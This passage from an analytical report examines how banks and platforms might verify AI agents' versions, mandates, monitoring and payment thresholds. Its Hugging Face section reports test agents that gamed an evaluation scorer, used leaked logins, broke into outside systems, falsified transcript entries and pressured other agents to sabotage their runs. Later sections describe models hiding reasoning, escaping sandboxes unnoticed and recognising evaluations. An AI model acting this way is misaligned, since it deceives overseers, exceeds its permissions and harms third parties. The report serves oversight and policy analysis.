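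The opposite problem arises when the model provider updates the model and the lamp maker has changed nothing. If the provider's terms allow updates, the update isn't tampering, but the agent is no longer the one that the bank assessed. Such changes are common. A 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected unannounced changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, though none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

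At that rate, a bank with 1,000 agents, each using a different endpoint, would receive about 860 alarms a year, nearly all of them for harmless changes. If all 1,000 agents used the same endpoint, a single update would set off 1,000 alarms at once. Suspending every agent whose model had changed would therefore be unreasonable.

The providers could solve most of this by signing a notice before each new version goes live. The bank could then check the changes it detects against the notices and investigate only those without one. Some unannounced changes would still be accidents rather than tampering. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

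### Who sets the reference version

No single party knows what the whole agent should contain. The developers know their weights and software, while the deployer knows its instructions, its suppliers and the tools the agent should use. A deployer such as the lamp maker could therefore sign a list of the developers' signed releases and the hashes of its own files. The agent's credential would contain the list's hash, and the agent would present an attestation with the same hash.

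Credentials do not necessarily record an agent's model or software version. Kroehl's sample credential lists the web addresses an agent may use, a limit on each transaction, permitted hours, an expiry date and an address for checking revocation, but it has no version field. A platform could therefore accept it from an agent whose software had changed completely since the deployer signed the credential. Adding the field would be easy, but the deployer would then have to issue a new credential after each update.

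A rogue employee who can sign the developer's releases could still approve an altered version. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring two people to sign each release and publishing every release in a log that outsiders can inspect. Letting the bank alone set the reference version would be a mistake, because the bank would have to approve every bug fix and its customers would run software with known flaws while they waited.

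As of December 2026, no payment network, cloud company or model provider appears to have published a rule requiring agents to prove they are unaltered. Neither Visa's published checks nor the announcement by Ant, Mastercard and Visa includes such a requirement. Cloud companies offer machines that can produce attestations, but mainly to let customers check the cloud rather than to check customers' agents.

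Outside testers have also lost some access. Cai and colleagues note that several major providers removed or restricted an API feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which makes one-word tests more expensive. OpenAI may have had other reasons, and its own API still accepted the shorter requests.

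## Checking that an agent acts in its deployer's interest

An agent can run exactly the software its deployer approved and still spend the deployer's money badly. Under the March 2026 proposal, platforms would therefore confirm that an agent is operating in its deployer's interest. This could mean that the agent stays within its mandate, follows its deployer's instructions, or does what is good for the deployer. Banks can check fairly well whether an agent stays within its mandate, but they are unlikely to be able to judge what is good for a customer.

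### Mandate, instruction and interest

Suppose the lamp maker's owners have signed a mandate that lets their agent spend up to $5,000 an order on materials from twelve listed suppliers until 31 December. On 20 October they instruct it to order 400 clear glass shades for delivery by 10 November. Their interest is to sell lamps at a profit, but they have never written this down because it seems obvious. The agent can satisfy one or two of the mandate, the instruction and the interest without satisfying all three.

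| What the agent does | Within the mandate? | Follows the instruction? | Serves the owners' interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a listed supplier $3,200 for 400 frosted shades | Yes | No | No |
| Pays a listed supplier $3,200 for 400 clear shades, although the shop that wanted the lamps cancelled that morning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finds the cancellation, orders nothing and asks the owners what to do | Yes | No | Yes |
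| Pays $5,200 for clear shades after a price rise, to save a $20,000 sale | No | Yes | Yes |

A bank that had the mandate and saw each payment could object only to the $5,200 payment, which the owners would have been glad to make. It would let through the payments for the frosted shades and for the shades that nobody needed.

The bank would need the owners' instruction and the supplier's invoice to catch the frosted shades. It could catch the unnecessary order only if it knew about the cancelled sale, how many shades the workshop already had, and whether another shop might take the lamps, which the owners themselves might not agree on.

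### What a signed mandate settles

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, uses mandates that the user signs to authorise an agent's payments. If the lamp maker's agent used it while the owners were away, a purchase would go roughly like this:

1. An owner asks for 400 clear shades. The agent writes down its understanding of the request in ordinary words, with an expiry date and, if the owner wishes, a list of permitted sellers or products. The owner reads this "intent mandate" and signs it.
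2. The agent shows the intent mandate to a glass supplier. The supplier sees what the owner asked for and can insist that the owner confirm the order if the request is unclear.
3. The supplier signs a list of the goods, the price and the terms, which commits it to that offer.
4. A separate "payment mandate" goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. It shows them that an agent took part and that the owner was not present.

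If the owner is present, they also check and sign the supplier's list, which produces a "cart mandate". This is much better evidence than the intent mandate because it covers the exact goods and price. The intent mandate covers a description that the agent wrote, so the owner may have approved wording drafted by an agent that misunderstood the request.

These records would narrow a later dispute. If frosted shades arrived, the supplier's signed list would show that it had promised clear ones. If the owner denied ordering anything, the signature would be evidence that somebody with the owner's key had approved the purchase. But if the intent mandate specified "good clear shades at a fair price" and the agent paid twice the usual price, the records would show what the owner signed and what the agent bought, and a person would still have to decide whether the price was fair. The card network's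 rules and the law would determine who bears the loss.

Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes enforcing mandates with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that would hold the deployer's money and release it only under set conditions. In one example, the deployer lets an agent buy up to three units of an item at $100 each from a named seller before a certain date. The contract checks the deployer's signature, the quantity, the price, the seller and the date, and blocks the payment if any is wrong. A deployer could instead set a standing rule, such as ten dollars a day for cloud services. Acharya argues that the contract would limit the damage even if someone took over the agent, but supports this with analysis, not tests. Acharya also concedes that an agent could still act in undesirable ways within its allowed scope.

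A dishonest seller could exploit that scope. Suppose the mandate allows up to $9 a shade and the usual price is $7. A seller whose web page steered the agent into paying $8.90 would make an extra $760 on 400 shades. The signatures would be genuine, the seller would be on the list and the price would be under the limit. The owners could lower the limit to $7.10, but then the agent could not buy anything if glass became slightly more expensive, and specifying every detail would leave it nothing to decide.

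Limits also have to hold when several copies of an agent spend at once. If the lamp maker's twelve copies each see $5,000 left in the day's budget and each pays $4,000 in the same second, the firm spends $48,000. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a larger system, sold by their company, ChainIT, that prevents this by reserving the money before it approves a payment, so two requests cannot use the same part of the budget. They also warn that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside the purpose its deployer gave it.

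*SoK*, a survey of agent payments, classed AP2 as a research proposal in early 2026 and found no widely adopted implementation of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

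OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to obtain a piece of secret data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

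The agents could discuss them because about 1,200 had found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. They did not submit these flags because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check, so the shortcut would have worked.

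Hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this imaginary check. Some thought data on Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. They used logins that real users had left exposed online, and also tried to open their own accounts, apparently without success. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for several hours. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group.

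The agents had exceeded their mandate, which did not include the internet or other companies' computers, and had ignored the instruction to use a particular weakness. OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do, so a faked pass would have been worse for it than an honest failure. However, an observer who assumed that OpenAI wanted high scores might have thought the agents were very loyal, because they worked hard, shared what they learned and rarely gave up.

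Some agents persuaded others to give up their tasks. An agent that coordinated much of the work appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results. Several of those agents crashed or ended their runs as a result. A purchasing agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent could face similar pressure, which a check of its files for tampering would miss. Persuasion may have been easier at OpenAI, though, because most of the agents ran on the same model and had the same goal.

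### Which checks could have caught it

OpenAI is about as easy to identify as a deployer can be, but that gave Hugging Face little protection. The agents used accounts belonging to people whose logins had leaked. Hugging Face rejected some requests as bots because they came from an OpenAI server. If every agent had presented a credential naming OpenAI, Hugging Face could have called the company on 11 July. Instead, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. But agents that use other people's logins are unlikely to present a credential that names their deployer.

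A tampering check on the models would have found nothing, since nobody had altered them, but a check on the machines around them might have found a problem. Some agents broke out of the isolated environments OpenAI had put them in and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. They could then appear to run one command while running another. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries of this kind, all of them apparently small tests. A check of the software at startup would have missed the change because the agents made it later. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not made the change.

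OpenAI enforced something like a mandate by blocking the agents' route to the internet, but the agents got round this through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. A spending limit is easier to enforce, because money stays in an account until the bank moves it. Hugging Face had no mandate to check the agents' actions against, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's systems. Reid and colleagues describe this as a general problem, with fewer of the controls within the deployer's reach as agents move from one organisation's systems to the open internet.

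The deployer's monitoring had the best chance of working, and it partly did. On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a test and found the agents using the package store as a message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the package store, so staff shut it down. They fixed some of the flaws, and tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI therefore had two warnings before the attack but no rule for acting on them. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

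OpenAI has also extended its use of AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. Fortune (2026) questioned how well such monitors work and quoted Greenblatt, one of the investigators, who found the AI-written analyses of the transcripts "often missing key details". An automated search for falsified entries missed even those made by the agent that had started the message board.

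In OpenAI's early experiments, agents attacked outside systems less than 1% as often when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. A second model that reviews risky commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both of these ordinary safeguards were off during the July tests. These are OpenAI's own results about its own products, but they suggest that a deployer can do a lot to control its agents before any platform becomes involved.

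Hugging Face's security team found and stopped the attack on its side, as OpenAI acknowledged. The team didn't need to know whose agents they were or what OpenAI wanted, because no customer has permission to run code on Hugging Face's production systems. A platform can enforce its own rules this way without judging what is in anyone's interest. But this approach wouldn't protect the lamp maker from a bad purchase, because an overpriced order for glass breaks none of the bank's rules.

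### What monitors can see

A bank has access to far less information about an agent than OpenAI's monitor does. It sees payments, and perhaps a mandate, but not the agent's reasoning. A model provider can read the instructions and reasoning that pass through its systems, so it can more easily notice when an agent has ignored its instructions. But it may not know what mandate the deployer gave the bank.

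The reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

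凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing anything down, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping a specified subject out of their written reasoning when the researchers told them to, although they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words.

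The test most relevant to banks used a monitor with access only to the models' actions. The researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

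These models were following an order to escape, so the figures don't show how often an agent would try to evade a monitor unprompted. A bank's monitoring task would be harder, because escaping from a sandbox takes unusual actions, whereas an agent that buys the wrong glass makes the same kind of payment as it would for the right one.

Testing an agent before admitting it to a platform would not solve this. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored. A bank's entry test might therefore show little about how an agent behaves once admitted.

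Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. Rein nevertheless advises treating an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record them as carefully as any other critical system. The false entries in OpenAI's transcripts support this advice. A bank following it would rely on its own payment records before any log that the agent supplies.

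### Why a very accurate monitor would mostly be wrong

False alarms, already a problem in detecting undeclared agents, are worse when a monitor is looking for something much rarer. Suppose a payment network handles 1,000,000 agents, of which 100 are acting outside their mandates in a way that a simple comparison doesn't reveal, for example by paying a listed supplier for something the mandate does not cover. A monitor catches 99% of these agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

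correct alerts = 99% of 100 = 99

false alerts = 1% of 999,900 = 9,999

share of alerts that are correct = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The network would get about 10,100 alerts, of which 99 would be correct. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take employees about 2,500 hours. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest agent in 10,000.

A second monitor of the same quality could check the agents that the first one flagged. It would keep 98 of the correct alerts and about 100 of the false ones, so roughly half of the remaining alerts would be correct. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Monitors that run on similar models may well flag the same harmless payments.

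The problem gets worse if the monitor checks every payment separately. The lamp maker's agent makes 40 payments a month. If each has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a month is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. A bank that froze an account after every alert would freeze about a third of its honest customers' accounts each month.

The same monitor's alerts would have been right much more often in OpenAI's July test, where misconduct was common. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents (it launched tens of thousands), the monitor would have flagged 693 of the 700 attackers and wrongly flagged 193 other agents, so 78% of its alerts would have been right. A monitor that is nearly useless to a bank watching the general public can therefore be useful to a developer watching a risky experiment.

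### Can a platform confirm interest at all?

The argument for an interest check depends on four assumptions. The deployer must have a definite interest, the platform must be able to identify it, the agent's conduct must show whether it serves that interest, and the platform must be able to act on what it finds without doing more harm than good.

For a routine purchase, the deployer usually has a definite interest. The lamp maker wants good glass at a low price. But its two owners may disagree about whether to build up stock before Christmas or save the cash, and an order can then serve only one owner's wishes. OpenAI's aims in July were also in tension, because it wanted agents persistent enough to show everything they could do but restrained enough to stay inside the test.

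Finding out what the deployer wants is much harder. To learn about the cancelled sale, the bank would have to read the lamp maker's email, and few customers would agree to this. Banks don't try to find this out when a customer's human employee makes a payment either. If a purchasing manager has authority to spend $5,000, the bank pays without asking whether frosted shades were a sensible choice, and leaves the owners to supervise the manager. This is a good reason to treat agents the same way and check only their authority.

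Unlike a bad purchasing manager, who harms one firm, a popular agent with a fault could harm thousands in the same week. A bank that serves many of those firms might notice that their agents had all begun to pay more to the same glass seller, a pattern that no single firm could see. The bank would then have a reason to warn its customers, even though it would not have confirmed whether any agent was acting in its deployer's interest.

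The assumption about conduct fails for the orders that matter most. In the table, a payment for shades that the firm needs looks exactly like a payment for shades that it doesn't, so even a better monitor couldn't use this data to tell them apart. Agents' reasoning might reveal the difference, but AISI's results suggest that it will become weaker evidence.

The base-rate example shows how much harm a platform could do by treating every alert as proof. If it freezes an honest firm's payment, the firm may lose a delivery. Asking the owner a question does much less harm, so a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful for deciding when to ask.

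Supporters of an interest check could reply that the deployer can confirm unusual payments, so platforms don't need to work out what the deployer wants, and that caps and delays limit the loss if something goes wrong. Blackburn and colleagues' system takes this approach. An agent acts alone within its limits, but a person must approve the exact payment if the payee is new, the destination has changed, the amount is higher than usual or the payment is irreversible.

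The reply is largely right for payments, because it gives the decision to the one party that knows the deployer's interest. It also means that the platform checks whether the owner consented rather than whether the agent served the owner's interest, and an owner can consent on the basis of a misleading summary that the agent wrote. A cap only reduces the loss. The system would never ask the owners about the order for shades that nobody needed, because the order would go to a familiar supplier at a normal price.

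Confirmation also becomes less practical as agents become more independent. *SoK* distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the "supervised" level, the agent handles types of transaction that people have approved in advance, and people decide the exceptions. Confirmation works well there. At the highest level, people set only goals and constraints, and nobody reviews individual transactions. A deployer who had to confirm many transactions would lose most of the benefit of such an agent.

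Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the seller has delivered, comes somewhat closer to checking the deployer's interest. *SoK* describes a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain in which an evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreed terms before the seller gets paid. This would help with the frosted shades, which the evaluator could compare with the order, but not with the cancelled sale, because 400 perfect clear shades would meet the terms. Anyone who gained control of the evaluator could release the money.

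None of these substitutes would have done much at Hugging Face. The agents made no payment that a bank could cap or hold in escrow, and nobody can take back a private file once it has been copied. Human approval for any connection to an outside system might have helped, but only if the agents could not bypass it the way they bypassed the network controls.

A platform can confirm that an agent has stayed within its mandate, and can ask the deployer about exceptions. If it has access to the agent's instructions, it can sometimes tell whether the agent followed them. It cannot generally confirm that the agent serves its deployer's interest, and a rule requiring this would probably lead to extra paperwork and many wrongly frozen accounts.

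Even a perfect check that an agent acts in its deployer's interest would let through the sham lamp company's agent, because that agent does what its deployer wants. The check would even help the criminal, because the bank would warn them whenever somebody else hijacked the agent.

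## Thresholds by transaction volume in finance

Banks handle far too many payments to investigate each one, so the law sets amounts above which a payment needs a record, a report or an identity check. The March 2026 proposal would similarly apply stricter checks to agents that move more money. Its recommendation sets no amount and does not specify whose transactions count towards the total. The second gap matters more, because a deployer can divide a large sum among as many agents as it likes.

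### What existing thresholds trigger

The best-known threshold is in the United States, where banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000 to FinCEN. If a shopkeeper deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must treat the two deposits as one if it knows they are for the same person. This rule will rarely affect AI agents because they don't handle cash, but it is a useful model for adding transactions together.

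For electronic transfers of $3,000 or more, US rules require the sender's bank or payment firm to record who sent the money, how much and to which institution, and to pass most of those details to the next institution in the chain. FinCEN also applies this "travel rule" to cryptocurrency businesses. The required details do not include whether a person or software ordered the transfer.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets an international standard that countries write into their own laws. The standard lets countries require less information about cross-border transfers of up to $1,000 or €1,000. Since the end of 2024, the EU has required the sender's and recipient's details on every cryptocurrency transfer that a crypto company handles, however small.

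| Rule | Amount | What it triggers | How small transactions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reports | More than $10,000 | A report to FinCEN | All cash in, or all cash out, for one person in one business day, if the institution knows of the connection |
| US transfer records | $3,000 or more | A record of the sender, most of which goes to the next institution | Each transfer counts separately, but splitting one to avoid the record is illegal |
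| FATF standard for one-off customers | Above $15,000 or €15,000; for crypto, above $1,000 or €1,000 | Verification of the customer's identity | Transactions that appear linked count as one |
| EU rules for crypto transfers | Any amount | Sender's and recipient's details accompany the transfer | Nothing to add, because every transfer needs them |
| EU rules for transfers to or from a wallet whose owner holds the keys | Above €1,000 | A check on whether the crypto company's customer controls that wallet | The test looks at the amount of the transfer |

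Deciding which transactions are linked takes some judgement. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 describes them as transactions with a similar origin, destination and purpose over a period, but it does not specify its length.

The thresholds for verifying identity mostly apply to people without an account, such as someone who sends money abroad from a shop counter. A bank identifies its account holders however much they spend, so the lamp maker had to name its owners before it paid its first invoice. US banks must also report suspicious transactions that total $5,000 or more, and the threshold for money transmitters is $2,000.

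### Why agents make splitting cheap

Splitting a large transaction into small ones so that none reaches a threshold is called structuring. Criminals have traditionally paid people to carry out the small transactions, and this is expensive. If each helper costs c a day and can move just under the threshold T, the cost as a share of the money moved is about

c / T

With a $1,000 threshold, paying a person $100 a day costs the criminal 10% of the money moved, while running an agent for 50 cents a day costs 0.05%. For an agent to cost 10% as well, the threshold would have to fall to $5, which would catch a great many ordinary purchases. In 2020, US regulators proposed lowering the $3,000 threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad. At $250, an agent would still cost only 0.2%.

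This calculation assumes that the criminal can give each new agent somewhere to keep money. That is easy with cryptocurrency because, as Allen and colleagues point out, people can create accounts and transfer funds without registering or identifying themselves. It is much harder at a bank, where each account in a new name requires a person or company that can pass the checks. A threshold therefore has little effect unless the platform applies it to each verified customer rather than to each piece of software.

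### One deployer with 1,000 agents

Suppose a platform applies stricter checks to anyone who moves at least $1,000 a day. A deployer runs 1,000 agents, and each moves $900 a day. Together they move $900,000 a day, but no agent reaches the threshold.

| Count by | Largest daily total the platform sees | Data it needs | Who has the data | How to avoid the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | $900 at most | The amount | Any platform that handles the payment | Make smaller payments |
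| Agent | $900 | An identifier that stays with the agent | Platforms where agents declare themselves | Start more agents |
| Deployer | $900,000 | Proof of who deployed each agent | Banks and card issuers, for their own customers | Register more companies, or use more platforms |
| Beneficial owner | $900,000, even if each agent has its own company | The owners of every company | Mainly banks, for their own customers | Put the companies in other people's names |

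To apply the threshold, a card issuer needs a company's total spending, even if each of the company's agents has its own card. The issuer can add up the spending on all the cards because its contract is with the company. Payment firms increasingly treat agents as separate spenders, which makes it tempting to count by agent instead. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate now give agents their own corporate cards for buying supplies, booking travel and paying vendors. Separate cards help a deployer limit what each agent spends.

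Counting by deployer works well if the agents all use one platform. It still works if the deployer spreads them over ten banks, because each bank would see $90,000 a day. The deployer could avoid this by registering 1,000 companies and giving each one agent. A bank that counted by beneficial owner would find the same name behind all 1,000, unless the deployer had listed other people as the owners. Cloud companies and most shops could not count this way because they do not collect owners' names.

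Each platform sees only what a deployer's agents do on that platform. US law protects banks that share information with one another about suspected money laundering, but sharing is voluntary and usually begins after someone has become suspicious. A common identifier for each deployer would make it easier to add up its agents' payments across platforms, but it would also let platforms combine their records of everything those agents do. Privacy-preserving codes that differ from platform to platform would prevent both.

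Counting by owner also burdens honest businesses. If an investment fund owned 200 unrelated companies, adding all their payments together would put every one of them over the threshold almost immediately. FinCEN's guidance on cash reports addresses this problem by letting banks presume that separately registered businesses are independent, even when they have the same owner. Banks must add the businesses' cash together only if there is evidence that they are not independent, such as one company paying another's bills.

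The same approach would suit agents. A platform could count by deployer, and count several companies together when it had evidence that someone was running them together, such as one wallet funding the agents of 1,000 new companies. This would take more work than a fixed rule, and a careful criminal would avoid leaving such evidence, but it would not penalise the fund's companies just for having the same owner.

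The length of time over which a platform counts also matters. An agent that moved $900 a day would take 1,000 days to move $900,000, but software can run for that long. A monthly total would catch that agent within days, though it would also catch many more ordinary customers. When a customer reaches a threshold, the platform should therefore compare the payments with what it expects of that customer. A supermarket chain can spend $900,000 a day on stock, but a month-old lamp company with two employees should be able to explain spending that much.

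### Structuring and harmless small payments

In the United States, splitting transactions to avoid the cash report or the transfer record is a crime, even if the money comes from a legal source. A bank can only infer that purpose from the pattern of transactions. Agents will make this harder because many will have good reasons to make large numbers of tiny payments.

HSBC and Ant Digital have already tested payments of this kind. *HSBC, Ant Digital Test AI-Agent Micropayments* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes agents paying for services with tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as digital tokens. Each payment was under $2 and settled in real time on a test network. An agent that bought 450 such services a day could spend up to $900 without trying to hide anything.

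Suppose two agents each make 300 payments of $3. One buys 300 weather forecasts from the same company. The other pays 300 new wallets, which all forward the money to one account. A rule based on amounts alone would flag both agents or neither. To tell them apart, a platform has to look at who received the money, whether they supplied anything for it and where it went next. Anyone can trace the money on a public blockchain, but they usually cannot see who owns the wallets. A bank knows its own customer's name but cannot trace the money after it reaches another bank.

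Spending limits can also produce patterns that look suspicious. If a company caps each agent's card at $900 a day, a busy agent will often spend just under $900, as would a person trying to avoid a $1,000 threshold. A bank that has the company's mandate on file can see that the cap explains the amounts. It should still add up the spending across all the company's cards, since a criminal could set the same cap.

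Legal responsibility is harder to assign when an agent splits payments on its own. Suppose the lamp maker's owners ask their agent to avoid payment delays. The agent finds that orders above $3,000 take an extra day, so it divides a $5,800 invoice into two payments of $2,900. The owners probably haven't committed a crime, because they did not know about the threshold or intend to avoid it. The agent cannot commit one, since the law does not treat it as a person. The bank may still have to report the payments if they appear designed to evade the rules. The owners' legal position would be much worse if the bank asked about the payments and they let the agent keep splitting them.

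Developers could prevent some of this by making the agent's payment tool pay each invoice in a single payment unless the supplier asks for instalments. That would be more dependable than instructing the agent to obey the law, because the agent could not reinterpret a restriction built into the tool.

### Registration as a condition of moving money

The March 2026 proposal would let financial firms allow only certified or registered agents to open accounts, move sums above a threshold, or convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Registration would presumably record who deployed an agent, and certification would also involve testing it. The proposal leaves open who would register or certify agents.

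The restriction on opening accounts is the strongest of the three, because the bank already has to identify somebody at that point. That restriction would not cover an agent that uses an account a person has already opened. The restriction on large sums depends on the counting rule. If the bank counted by agent, the deployer of the 1,000 agents would never have to register any of them.

Restricting conversion can hinder the many criminals who eventually need ordinary money. But an agent could pay someone with an exchange account to convert the coins, and the exchange would see only a human customer. Some agents might not need to convert anything. *SoK* points out that x402, the protocol for paying software services, lets agents buy computing without a human authorising each payment. A hostile agent could therefore pay stablecoins to any server company that accepts them.

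Registering every temporary copy of an agent would be impractical. It would be easier to register the deployer and the software version once and let copies use that registration, as long as the platform added their payments together.

JPMorgan Chase already blocks AI agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have just given the agent their card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The restriction doesn't depend on the transaction amount, and it favours payment methods that identify the agent to the bank. It works only when the bank can tell that an agent is using the card.

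### Stablecoins and machine payments

Agents are likely to use cryptocurrency when they first try new ways of paying, because a bank would have to put them through onboarding and anti-money-laundering checks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* predicts that early experiments will take place in decentralised finance, where software can already control a wallet and trade without anyone opening an account for it. But cryptocurrency is still little used for payments, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge, so most agent payments will probably keep going through banks and cards for now.

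With x402, a purchase takes four steps:

1. The lamp maker's agent asks a server for today's glass prices.
2. The server replies with the web's standard code for "payment required", the price and instructions for paying.
3. The agent signs a payment of 39 cents in stablecoins and repeats its request with the payment attached.
4. The seller, or a service working for it, checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain, and the server sends the prices.

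The seller learns the agent's wallet address but needs no account, name or billing agreement. This is convenient for a 39-cent purchase, but the seller cannot tell whether 1,000 wallets all belong to the same customer.

The Machine Payments Protocol, written by Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, can also handle many purchases as one session. The agent sets aside money at the start and signs a voucher each time it uses the service, and the seller later collects what it is owed. If an agent made 10,000 one-cent purchases, paying for each through x402 would produce 10,000 transfers, but a session could settle them all in one transfer of $100. A platform can therefore tell little about an agent's behaviour from its number of transactions unless it knows which protocol the agent uses. In early 2026, *SoK* described the Machine Payments Protocol as the more mature of the two because it was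 already running on Tempo's live network. x402 was not yet standardised, though Coinbase and other early adopters were using it.

Several companies could check parts of these payments. Suppose the deployer of the 1,000 agents buys $900,000 of stablecoins at an exchange and sends $900 to each agent's wallet. The exchange knows the customer's name and can see the total and all 1,000 destinations. The EU rules require it to record details of every transfer, although each is too small to trigger the check on who controls the wallet. The exchange is therefore in the best position to add up transfers by deployer. It would see none of this if the agents had earned their coins by selling services to other agents.

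A wallet provider that holds its customers' keys can also add up transactions across a customer's wallets and refuse payments. A company that only supplies wallet software may not know its users' names or what they spend, and it falls largely outside the US rules. The stablecoin's issuer can watch transfers between all the wallets on a public blockchain and may be able to freeze the coins, but it knows the names only of customers who buy coins from it or redeem them directly. For everyone else, it can add up transfers by wallet address and look for signs that wallets are connected, such as 1,000 wallets that received their first coins from the same place.

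The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, makes stablecoin issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. They must therefore run anti-money-laundering and sanctions programmes, keep records, and monitor and report suspicious transactions. They must also be technically able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest.

The identification duty covers the issuer's account holders and "high-value transactions", for which the Act gives no figure. Most wallets that hold a stablecoin have no account with its issuer, and payments of $900 are unlikely to count as high-value. The law therefore requires issuers to look for suspicious patterns among the 1,000 wallets, but probably not to find out who deployed the agents. Regulators could narrow the gap by requiring exchanges and wallet providers to pass on a deployer identifier.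 Direct payments between two wallets whose owners hold their own keys would still carry no identifier.

### Tests in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's regulators are preparing trials that could show whether agents can carry a deployer's identity between payment firms. On 27 August 2026 they selected 36 uses of AI from nearly 100 proposals, according to *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, an announcement from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the banks. The selected projects involve 30 financial institutions and 27 technology companies. They concentrate on agents and include account opening and payments. Technical trials were due to start later in the year, so there were no results as of August.

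The most relevant trial is by HKT Payment, part of a Hong Kong telecoms group, which plans an "Agentic ID" that uses credentials and zero-knowledge proofs to tie each agent to a verified person or company (HKT, 2026). The ID is meant for agents that make payments, top up wallets and send money between institutions. If every institution could recognise the same deployer, they could add up the payments of its 1,000 agents across all the institutions where those agents had accounts. If the proofs instead hid the deployer and showed each institution a different code, payments could be added up only within a single institution. HKT emphasises users' control over their private information in its announcement but doesn't explain which design it will use.

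Octopus, which runs the city's widely used payment card, has chosen a more cautious trial. According to Octopus (2026), its agents will help customers find services and prepare payment requests, and will complete selected payments only under customer-approved instructions. Requiring approval is a good way to protect customers from an agent's mistakes, but the trial would reveal little about deployers who want to avoid a threshold.

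Hong Kong's regulators apparently see payments by AI agents mainly as a convenience. The MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* (2026) puts "Agentic payment" under customer experience rather than fraud prevention or risk management. The MPFA is the city's pension regulator.

On 2 November, the monetary authority launched Project SAGE to study how to verify an agent's identity and authority. Possible uses include company purchasing and payments between machines (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance*, 2026). In a discussion paper published the same day, the monetary authority asked banks whether there should be a central registry of trusted agents and know-your-agent standards, the Chinese news site 金融界 (2026) reported. Such a registry could provide the certifier that the March proposal lacks, but so far the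 monetary authority has only asked the industry about it.

### Pilots with companies' payments

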